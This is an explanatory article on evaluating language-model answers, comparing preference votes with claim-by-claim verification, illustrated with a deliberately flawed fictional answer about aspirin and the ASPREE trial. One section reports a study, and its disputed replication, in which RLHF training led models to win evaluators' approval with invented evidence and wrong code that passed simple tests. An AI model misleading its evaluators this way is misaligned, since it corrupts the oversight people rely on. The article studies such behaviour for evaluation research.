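# Evaluation designs for detecting omitted facts, bad citations and flawed reasoning in model outputs

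## Two ways to judge a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. People ask these models about medicine, law, science and other subjects, and the researchers who build them have two broad methods for telling good answers from bad ones. In a preference vote, a person or another model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, usually without giving a reason. In verification, somebody checks a specific claim, citation or inference from an answer against evidence that could show it to be wrong.

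The two methods can disagree about the same answer. An answer may read well and still omit an important fact, cite a source that does not support its claim, or draw a conclusion that does not follow. A short answer about aspirin has all three faults.

### The aspirin answer

Suppose somebody asks whether healthy people over 70 should take aspirin every day, and a model replies:

> Yes, a daily low-dose aspirin is a sensible precaution for a healthy person over 70. The ASPREE trial compared aspirin with a placebo in more than 19,000 older adults, and the people on aspirin had fewer heart attacks (McNeil et al., 2018). Because cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death at this age, fewer heart attacks mean a longer life.

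The answer is fictional, but the trial, ASPREE (Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly), is real. Between 2010 and 2014, its investigators enrolled 19,114 people in Australia and the United States who were 70 or older (65 or older for Black and Hispanic participants in the United States) and had no cardiovascular disease, dementia or physical disability. They randomly assigned 9,525 participants to take 100 mg of aspirin a day and 9,589 to take a placebo. Median follow-up was 4.7 years.

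A second answer begins "Probably not", explains that the trial found no gain in healthy life and more serious bleeding, and ends by suggesting a talk with a doctor. A reader with a minute to spare could easily vote for the first answer, because it is direct, names a large trial, has a reference, and ends with a reason that sounds like common sense. The second answer is hedged and a bit discouraging. The reader can't tell from the page that the first answer has a problem, because its most serious fault is an omission.

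A checker would open the trial's papers. The citation "McNeil et al., 2018" is ambiguous, because it fits three ASPREE papers in the same journal. The heart-attack figures are in the one on cardiovascular events and bleeding, which reported that 171 people had heart attacks on aspirin and 184 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.15. The data are therefore compatible with anything from aspirin cutting heart attacks by about a quarter to aspirin raising them by 15%. The investigators described the rates as similar.

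The missing sentence is about bleeding, a word that appears in the paper's title. In the same paper, 361 people on aspirin had a major hemorrhage, against 265 on placebo. "Major" means a bleeding stroke, other symptomatic bleeding inside the skull, or bleeding elsewhere that led to a transfusion, a hospital stay, surgery or death. The hazard ratio was 1.38, with an interval from 1.18 to 1.62, well above 1. The aspirin group had 96 more people with a major bleed and 13 fewer with a heart attack than the placebo group, which was almost the same size.

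The trial also found no evidence that aspirin lengthens life. Its main outcome was survival free of dementia and lasting disability, which aspirin did not extend. McNeil and Woods (2018) reported 21.5 events (death, dementia or persistent disability) per 1,000 person-years on aspirin and 21.2 on placebo. For deaths alone, McNeil and Nelson (2018) counted 558 on aspirin and 494 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.14. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were lower on aspirin, 91 against 112, though that difference could be chance. Deaths from cancer were higher, 295 against 227. A treatment can reduce deaths from one cause while total deaths stay the same or rise, a possibility the answer's last sentence leaves out.

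A careful checker would conclude that ASPREE does not support the claim that aspirin lengthens life, but would not conclude that aspirin shortens it. McNeil and Nelson called the excess of deaths unexpected and urged caution, because it had not appeared in earlier prevention trials and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes they had examined.

The opening "Yes" is harder to grade because advice involves judgement as well as counts. McNeil, Tonkin and colleagues (2025), in *From the ASPREE investigators*, report that guideline committees in the United States, Europe and elsewhere recommended against routine aspirin for preventing a first cardiovascular event in older adults. They were replying to Wittes and colleagues, who had called ASPREE an "uninformative trial" that led to misinformed guidelines, so the weight of the trial is in dispute. *Aspirin,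 cardiovascular events, and major bleeding in older adults* (2025), a longer follow-up of the participants, again shows no long-term reduction in major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.04) and more major bleeding (1.24). McNeil noted that the trial did not directly test whether healthy older people who already take aspirin should stop. A checker can fairly mark the "Yes" as contrary to current guidelines, and should record the dispute next to the verdict.

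### Preference votes and the Bradley-Terry model

To collect preference votes, an evaluator shows two answers, A and B, to a reader or to a judge, which is a language model that assesses another model's output. The reader or judge picks one. After many votes on many pairs, the evaluator wants to score each answer, or each model that writes answers, on a single scale.

The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, a for A and b for B, and ties the scores to the votes by this formula:

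P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further a rises above b, the closer the probability gets to 1.

Suppose 100 readers compare the two aspirin answers and 75 of them choose the first, A. The odds in its favor are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a − b = ln 3, or about 1.10. If b is set to 0, a is 1.10, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1.10)), or about 0.75, which matches the share of readers who chose A. Scores of 6.10 and 5 would fit the votes equally well, because only the difference matters.

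The formula also gives probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. If a third answer, C, loses to B in 60% of votes, then b − c is ln 1.5, about 0.41. That makes a − c about 1.50, so under the model A has about an 82% chance of beating C. Percentages from real votes seldom fit together this neatly, so the evaluator uses software to find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The software does this by maximizing the sum, over all votes, of ln P(winner beats loser).

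This assumes that one number per answer is enough. If readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60 to 40 and with equally many votes on each pair, the model's best fit gives all three the same score. The scores then don't show the disagreement, which might have been the interesting part.

More importantly here, the score shows which answer wins but not why. Those 75 votes might come from readers who liked the firm "Yes", trusted the reference or found the second answer dull. Perhaps ten of the 25 dissenters knew about the bleeding. The difference in scores is 1.10 in each case. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, point out that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. The format often leaves no room for a reason. Hou and colleagues told their judges to weigh relevance, accuracy,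 clarity and the use of citations, and then to reply with a single letter. Length can also sway the vote, and they list it as a common source of bias in preference data.

Votes are still useful for judging qualities that are hard to write down as a list of requirements but that a reader can recognize at a glance, such as a considerate tone or an explanation pitched at the right level. Developers use preference data to train models as well as to rank them, so a model can learn to repeat faults that voters overlook.

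### Verification

A verification consists of a named item, evidence, and a verdict. The item is often a claim, meaning one statement in an answer that can be checked by itself, but it can also be a citation or a step from one statement to the next. The evidence must be able to count against the item, so rereading the answer and finding it plausible does not qualify.

The aspirin answer splits into five claims.

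| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people over 70 should take aspirin daily | Guideline position reported by McNeil and colleagues | Contradicted |
| ASPREE compared aspirin with placebo in more than 19,000 older adults | Enrollment figures in McNeil and Woods | Supported |
| People on aspirin had fewer heart attacks | Event counts in McNeil | Supported as a count, not as an effect of aspirin |
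| Cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death at this age | Background in McNeil | Supported |
| Taking aspirin means a longer life | Death counts in McNeil and Nelson | Unsupported |

A second checker can dispute each row by going back to the evidence, which a vote doesn't allow. For example, someone who thinks the third verdict is too harsh can look up the same interval in the same table of heart attacks and challenge it.

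The table leaves room for a confusion, though, because "is this right?" can mean at least three different things.

One way to judge an answer is to check whether its claims are true. The checker may use any good evidence, whether or not the answer cites it.

Citation support is whether the cited source backs the claim, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. An answer might correctly warn that aspirin causes bleeding but cite a paper on blood-pressure tablets, which doesn't support the warning. Or it might falsely say that guideline committees still recommend aspirin for everybody over 70 and cite an old leaflet that supports the claim.

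*Does the conclusion follow?* A checker can accept every premise and still reject the inference. Suppose aspirin prevents some heart attacks and cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death. It doesn't follow that people who take aspirin live longer, because the premises don't rule out more deaths from other causes. An inference can also be valid when a premise is false. If aspirin halved the death rate at every age, people who took it would live longer on average, but it doesn't halve the death rate. A single mark of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the answer needs a premise corrected or its reasoning repaired.

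None of the three questions reveals the missing fact about bleeding, because there is no sentence to look up, no citation to open and no step to test. A checker could go through the answer line by line and still not notice the omission. To catch it, the checker has to write a list, before grading, of the facts a complete answer should contain, called reference facts.

### The basic measures

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true or supported. In the table above, three of the five claims pass if the checker reads the heart-attack claim as a plain statement of numbers, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6. If the checker reads it as a statement about what aspirin does, only two pass and precision drops to 0.4. Because one judgement about wording can change the score this much, a precision figure is hard to interpret without the rules used to produce it.

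Factual recall is the share of the reference facts that the answer contains. A checker might list five for the aspirin question:

- a large placebo-controlled trial has tested daily aspirin in healthy older people;
- aspirin did not extend life free of dementia and disability;
- it did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease;
- it raised the rate of major bleeding;
- guideline committees advise against starting it routinely.

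The answer contains only the first of the five facts, so recall is 1/5, or 0.2. A different checker might list different facts, which would change the score.

Precision and recall are each of little use alone. An answer containing only the sentence "ASPREE compared aspirin with a placebo in 19,114 older people" would have a precision of 1 and the same recall of 0.2. A long answer could have a recall of 1 because it covers all five facts, but low precision because it also makes fifteen false claims.

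Human checkers and judges can both make mistakes when they apply these two measures. A judge can compare two answers and return one vote, or check five claims against the trial's papers and return five verdicts. In either case, somebody has to measure how often it is wrong.

One way is to use a planted error, which is a fault the tester puts into a text on purpose. The tester might take a sound answer on aspirin and swap two numbers, so that it wrongly lists 265 people as bleeding on aspirin and 361 on placebo. The swap is the planted error, and the original text is its clean twin. Because the tester knows where the fault is, nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the evaluator should have found it.

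Suppose the tester prepares 20 such pairs and shows all 40 texts to a judge in mixed order. The detection rate is the share of faulty texts that the judge flags, so if it flags 15 of the 20, the rate is 0.75. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts that it flags, so if it flags 4 of the 20, the rate is 0.2. A judge that flagged every text would have a perfect detection rate of 1, and only its false-alarm rate, also 1, would show that it wasn't separating faulty texts from sound ones.

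## What preference votes reward and what they miss

Votes usually come without reasons. If researchers know which answers were longer, more confident, better cited or wrong, they can estimate what swayed the voters by measuring how strongly each feature correlates with winning.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

In an early test of this kind, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, 2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) marked each text yes or no for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusals to answer. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they chose. Like a preference vote, a single overall score doesn't show the reader's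 reasons.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency, which here means misreporting something in the user's request, also lowered it, but far less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the data provide little evidence about them.

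The likely explanation is that factual errors take more effort to notice than refusals, because the reader has to know the fact or look it up. Annotators also agreed with one another much more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

Annotators who are asked about factual errors separately can still be influenced by a text's other flaws. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including some texts that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were off topic, but no more likely than the others to be false or to contradict themselves. The annotators still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They didn't mark these texts down for everything, since their ratings for repetition, refusals and formatting were about the same. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression made the annotators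 readier to see factual errors and self-contradictions.

A second experiment tested the effect of tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the three researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 for each kind of error. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones.

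Hedging made answers look less accurate to crowdworkers, who thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. The experiment is limited because its models date from 2023 and its comparison labels came from the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. They acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the firm "Yes" that opens the fictional aspirin answer would make a reader less likely to look for the error.

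### Citations in two public arenas

A citation is supposed to help with this by telling the reader where to check, but it can also just make an answer look better supported than it is. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied both possibilities on a public website where anyone could ask two unnamed models with web search a question and vote for the better answer. Over seven weeks, the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

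To estimate what the voters liked, they added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. With one feature, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + βx)))

As before, a and b are the scores of the two models. The new term x measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, on a normalized scale, and β is the weight on x that best fits the votes. If β is 0, the feature makes no difference.

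The coefficient (β) for length was 0.334, so if two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win about 58% of the time. The coefficient fell to 0.156 when the user only wanted to look up a fact. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit increase would give an answer about a 55% chance of winning.

Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether the content of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims and labelled the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which correspond to winning chances of 57.2% and 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

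Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to sources loosely related to the topic, and others were attached to claims that differed slightly from what the page said. A voter would have had to open and read the page to notice, and most people comparing two chatbots probably don't.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that the study is correlational, so voters may have been responding to something else that comes with more citations, such as a more thorough answer. A sample of 800 conversations might also be too small to reveal a modest penalty for contradicting citations, so the result doesn't prove that voters ignore them.

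In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar website for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. By January 2026 the site had collected 20,832 votes.

| Feature of the answer | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
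| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| More contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

The researchers favored answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down those whose citations didn't. The number of citations hardly mattered to them.

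Part of the difference between the sites' results may well be that experts check citations and the public doesn't, since a researcher who knows the field will recognize some of the papers and remember roughly what they found. But the sites also differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, while the models in Search Arena retrieved their own material from the open web. Zhao and colleagues also converted every answer to plain text in a uniform format, to remove the influence of bold type and bullet points. The questions differed too. The weights may not be directly comparable, because each depends on how widely the answers on its own site vary. If uniform formatting also made the answers more alike in length, the weight for length could shrink even if voters liked long answers just as much. An experiment with both groups voting on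 the same answers would separate the effect of the voters from these other differences.

Expert voters also disagree with one another. When a second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the SciArena comparisons, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyzes *MultiPref*, a different collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so the expert preference on half the collection depends on the rule for breaking ties. *Whose Gold?* warns in its full title that small leaderboards hide such disagreement. A ranking of six models averages over thousands of votes and can look settled even when the verdict on any single answer is close to arbitrary.

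### Separating the influence of citations from everything else

Suppose a strong model wins often because it explains things well, and it also happens to cite a wide range of papers. Anyone who only compares winners with losers will conclude that voters like answers that cite a wide range of papers. Hou and colleagues used mixed-effects regression to try to remove this kind of confusion from 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons.

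The method gives each of the 23 models its own baseline chance of winning, which can vary with the kind of question. It then estimates how much a difference in citations changes that chance. The method is called "mixed" because it combines effects common to all the data, such as the influence of citing more papers, with effects that vary by group, such as the strength of each model.

One of the features, citation diversity, needs a definition. It is the Shannon index, a standard measure of variety:

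diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and citing each paper twice doesn't change that. If five of eight citations go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, diversity falls to about 1.55.

Hou and colleagues also had four openly available models judge the same pairs of answers: the general-purpose models Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and Skywork, which its developers trained specifically to compare answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features stay equal. "n.s." marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

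| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2 (n.s.) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

The researchers liked variety in the citations but disliked a large number of them. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a slight preference for more citations in votes from the same site. One possible explanation is that when the number of citations rises but diversity stays fixed, the answer is citing the same papers repeatedly, which is tiresome to read. Zhao and colleagues reported on the number of citations without adjusting for diversity. Hou and colleagues also excluded ties and adjusted for each answer's content,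 so repetition may not fully explain the difference.

None of these features measures whether the cited papers support the claims. A diverse list of papers can still fail to support them, so we can't tell from the table whether voters checked the citations.

Three of the four judges favored longer answers by 9 to 11 points, where the researchers had no clear preference. Hou and colleagues added an instruction to ignore length, but at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. An evaluator who adds such a line to the prompt shouldn't assume that it removes the bias.

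In a smaller data set called ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons by 31 PhD-level annotators, the annotators also preferred more diverse citations (+11.7 points) and fewer of them (−6.5). They penalized answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1), a fault visible on the page. The judges did not clearly penalize it.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists without changing the text of the answers. When they scrambled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, the judges' preference for the damaged answer dropped by 6 to 20 points, so the judges do react to the reference list. Strangely, wrong years in the past lowered preference more than years in the future, even though a paper from the future can't exist. When the web addresses were shuffled so that titles no longer matched their links, preference dropped by only 2 to 4 points, and the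 effect was clear for just two of the four judges. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they could only go by how the list looked.

None of these four models was proprietary, but in 2025 Zhao and colleagues also tested several proprietary models, asking each to predict which answer the expert voters had chosen. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing expert voters with a model judge therefore changes what the vote measures, whether or not the experts were right.

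### Training a model to win approval

The studies described so far kept the answers fixed and examined the voters. Developers also use votes to train models, which could make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to predict human approval, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

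*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a reading-comprehension task to test whether this training makes errors harder for people to spot. A model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. 35 paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, using the story and the model's argument. They earned more for getting it right.

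Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The first imitated people's judgments of arguments in this same task. Training with it raised the evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The second was based on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and training with it raised the error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%. In both cases the trained model won more approval but barely improved, if at all, at choosing the correct answer.

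The most worrying result is that evaluators accepted more wrong answers as correct after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, 65.1% compared with 41.0% before. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument cited made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing with it.

Evaluators' error rate also rose on a programming task, from 31.3% to 45.7%. The evaluators could run the programs and write their own tests, and they usually wrote three to five simple ones. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed all of these tests.

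These results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories had been severely shortened for training. The average story is about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the model saw fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, the model could learn only to make its answers sound correct.

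Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but it can't be the only cause of the original finding.

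Wen replied that the reward model wasn't given the story because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't been given it either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper doesn't mention this choice. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but question whether this experiment shows it happening under normal training.

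They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific setting that produced the 58.5%. The experiment therefore has a narrower use, but it is the one that matters for evaluation. Careful people with the story in front of them and money at stake accepted most of the wrong answers, regardless of how the model came to write those arguments. A reader casting a quick, unpaid vote is unlikely to do better. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces such arguments.

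### The case for votes

Some of the same data support the use of preference votes. In a side experiment, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with citations switched off so that links couldn't sway voters. Voters rated the two versions about equally overall but preferred the one with search on questions that asked for a fact. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this to its more precise dates, names and statistics. Voters can evidently recognize some differences in substance, or at least in how specific an answer is, without opening a source.

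Only 19.3% of the requests in Search Arena were meant to look up a fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations, analysis or creative writing. Many of these have no correct answer to compare with, and only the person who asked knows what they wanted. When three experts judged 100 of the response pairs, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement must come from careless voting, but some surely arose because the experts had to guess what the user wanted. A checklist written by those experts would contain the same guesses.

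Users' tastes are hard to write into a checklist because they can differ even among experts reading about science. In the analysis by Hou and colleagues, the ResearchQA annotators strongly preferred longer answers (+21.4 points), while the SciArena researchers had no clear preference. Rewarding length would therefore suit only the ResearchQA annotators, and rewarding brevity would not suit either group very well.

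Two corrected answers about aspirin can both contain all five reference facts and make only true claims, but present them in a different order. One begins with the trial's enrollment figures and doesn't mention the bleeding risk until the fourth sentence. The other first tells the reader that aspirin probably won't help and may cause bleeding, then gives the figures. Both have the same factual precision and recall, but a worried 72-year-old would easily choose between them. I can't think of a better way to find out which one such readers prefer than to ask a few of them.

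Preference votes work well when voters can judge the quality in question from the text alone and are the intended readers or people much like them. Choosing between two tones for a customer-service assistant meets both conditions, as does ranking models on short stories. Comparing two medical summaries meets them only after someone has checked both, and some evaluation designs combine checks and votes in roughly that order. Collecting many votes and using them to compare models also helps, because a single vote on a single answer is weak evidence.

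Even many good votes only rank answers against one another. Researchers voting on SciArena could choose "both bad", and did so 587 times. A Bradley-Terry score can't express that verdict, because only the differences between scores count. Someone who needs to know whether the winning answer is accurate enough to use has to check its claims.

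## Checking the claims an answer makes

Checking an answer claim by claim takes five steps. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, restores the context that each claim needs, retrieves evidence, gives a verdict on each claim, and computes factual precision. These steps require many decisions, even for the three-sentence aspirin answer. People can do every step by hand, but most evaluation systems use language models for some or all of them.

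### From an answer to a score

The second sentence of the aspirin answer combines a sound claim about the size of the trial with a misleading one about heart attacks, so a single verdict on the sentence would be wrong about one of them. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues built FActScore to address this problem. A language model breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and the evaluator checks each fact against a trusted source. Min and colleagues tried it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The score is the text's factual precision.

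A claim may no longer make sense when it is separated from the rest of the answer. "The people on aspirin had fewer heart attacks" doesn't identify the people or the comparison group, and a search for it could return any aspirin trial. The checker rewrites it as "In the ASPREE trial, participants who took aspirin had fewer heart attacks than participants who took a placebo." The checker also changes "at this age" in the answer's last sentence to "among people over 70".

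SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses one model call to make each claim self-contained and another to decide whether it is relevant to the question. It then searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict. This is slow because one claim can take up to 13 calls, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026): two to prepare it, five to write search queries, five to run the searches and one for the verdict.

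Some statements can't be checked. VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer also published in 2024, separates verifiable claims from opinions and other uncheckable content. Such a filter might well remove the aspirin answer's opening claim, because "a sensible precaution" is partly an opinion. Three of the remaining four claims pass on the lenient reading of the heart-attack claim, so precision would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. But the opening claim is the recommendation, which the reader is most likely to act on, and it would go unchecked. The checker could instead restate it as "Guidelines recommend daily aspirin for healthy people over 70" and mark it false, although the answer never mentioned guidelines.

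### How splitting goes wrong

A splitter that cuts too finely can raise the score without any change to the answer. Take the claim that ASPREE compared aspirin with a placebo in more than 19,000 older adults. A keen splitter could turn it into five:

- ASPREE was a trial;
- it tested aspirin;
- it had a placebo group;
- it had more than 19,000 participants;
- the participants were older adults.

Suppose an answer makes five claims and three pass, so its precision is 0.6. If an evaluator splits one of the passing claims into five smaller claims, all true, the answer has nine claims, seven of which pass, and its precision rises to 0.78. An evaluator who compares two answers therefore has to split both by the same rules, and even then an answer padded with easy facts has an advantage.

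Zheng and colleagues measured how well several systems split answers by comparing their claims with lists that people had annotated. Extraction precision is the share of the system's claims that match one on the list, and extraction recall is the share of the list that the system finds. They combine the two into one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the annotated list for the aspirin answer has five claims, and the fine splitter produces nine claims of which five match, extraction precision is 5/9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.71. FActScore's F1 was only 0.31 on FaStFact-Bench, a human-annotated collection. After inspecting cases, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the older systems tend to extract too many small or redundant claims. Their matching rule is crude because it compares the claims' wording, so it could miss a good paraphrase.

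Splitting can also drop a qualifier. Suppose a better answer advises that "healthy people over 70 who have never had a heart attack or stroke should not start daily aspirin", and the splitter shortens this to "people over 70 should not start daily aspirin". The search then finds that doctors prescribe aspirin to many people who have already had a heart attack, and the checker marks sound advice as false. Similarly, if the answer says that aspirin *may* have prevented a few heart attacks and the splitter drops the "may", the checker wrongly faults the answer for overstating the evidence. A simple precaution is to show the checker the original sentence next to the extracted claim.

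True claims can mislead when a reader puts them together. Consider this version of the answer:

> In ASPREE, 91 people on aspirin died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 112 on placebo. Cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death at this age.

Both sentences are true, so the precision is 1. Most readers would conclude that aspirin helps older people live longer, but more people died in the aspirin group overall. That conclusion goes unchecked because the answer doesn't state it. A checker can add it to the list as an implied claim and test it like the others. The checker has to judge what readers will infer, though, and two checkers may well disagree.

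### Searching once for several claims

Checking the two ASPREE claims in the aspirin answer requires the same trial papers, but a system that handles each claim separately will search for them twice. Zheng and colleagues' system, EAVer, groups claims about the same person, thing or event. The model rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group and writes a short summary of what it found, which it can reuse for later claims.

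Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to follow this routine by having it imitate demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave Opus the correct verdicts, had it write worked demonstrations with real searches, and kept 1,447 after quality checks.

The table shows some of their results on FaStFact-Bench. The false-support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a system accepts as supported. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a system can't do well just by accepting every claim.

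| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | False-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | None | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 70.7% | 61.5% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

The search counts are averages over this collection and a second one. EAVer performs best and uses far fewer searches, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. The three older methods also ran on GPT-4.1 here, and all had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 without any search, so searching doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a verdict only counts when the system's claim matches an annotated one, so systems that split answers differently are graded on somewhat different claims.

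EAVer's shortcut of often judging high-confidence claims without looking anything up also carries a risk. On the second collection, about 15% of its verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong, compared with 33% for medium-confidence claims and 20% for low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues think that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which are easy to confuse.

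### What the judge must be shown

If a judge sees only the answer, it must rely on what it remembers and on how the answer reads. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a paper from the company Hosho, tested how much this matters by comparing the same judge's verdicts on the same items with and without the source material.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model being judged replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply sounds careful, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The judge caught the error once it could read the passages.

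Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which can be written with the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A judge's score is the average of the share of faulty items it catches and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. A judge that catches 75% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones scores 0.775. On 1,100 claims labelled by people, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

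The judge can check claims against excerpts instead of the whole source. In a smaller test, Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms, and it still found almost as many errors. Giving the judge a source from a different item was worse than giving it no source, raising the number of false complaints per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

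Many evaluators already have a reference answer written by a person, but on news summaries, showing the judge a reference alongside the article made its complaints less accurate. With only the article, 73.9% of the judge's complaints were correct, compared with 54.4% when it had neither the article nor a reference. Adding a correct reference summary to the article lowered the figure to 57.9%, which removed 82% of the gain. This is probably because one good summary can include facts that another leaves out. The judge seems to have treated anything missing from the reference as an error, even when the article supported it.

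A reference did help when a question had one correct answer. On those questions, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference alone and 0.852 with the background material alone. Part of that lead comes from easy cases where the answer repeats the reference. Each result comes from one judge and one data set, although each comparison was run three times.

Bad verdicts do more damage when a model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision.

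| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| A correct list of failures from the checking program | 90% |

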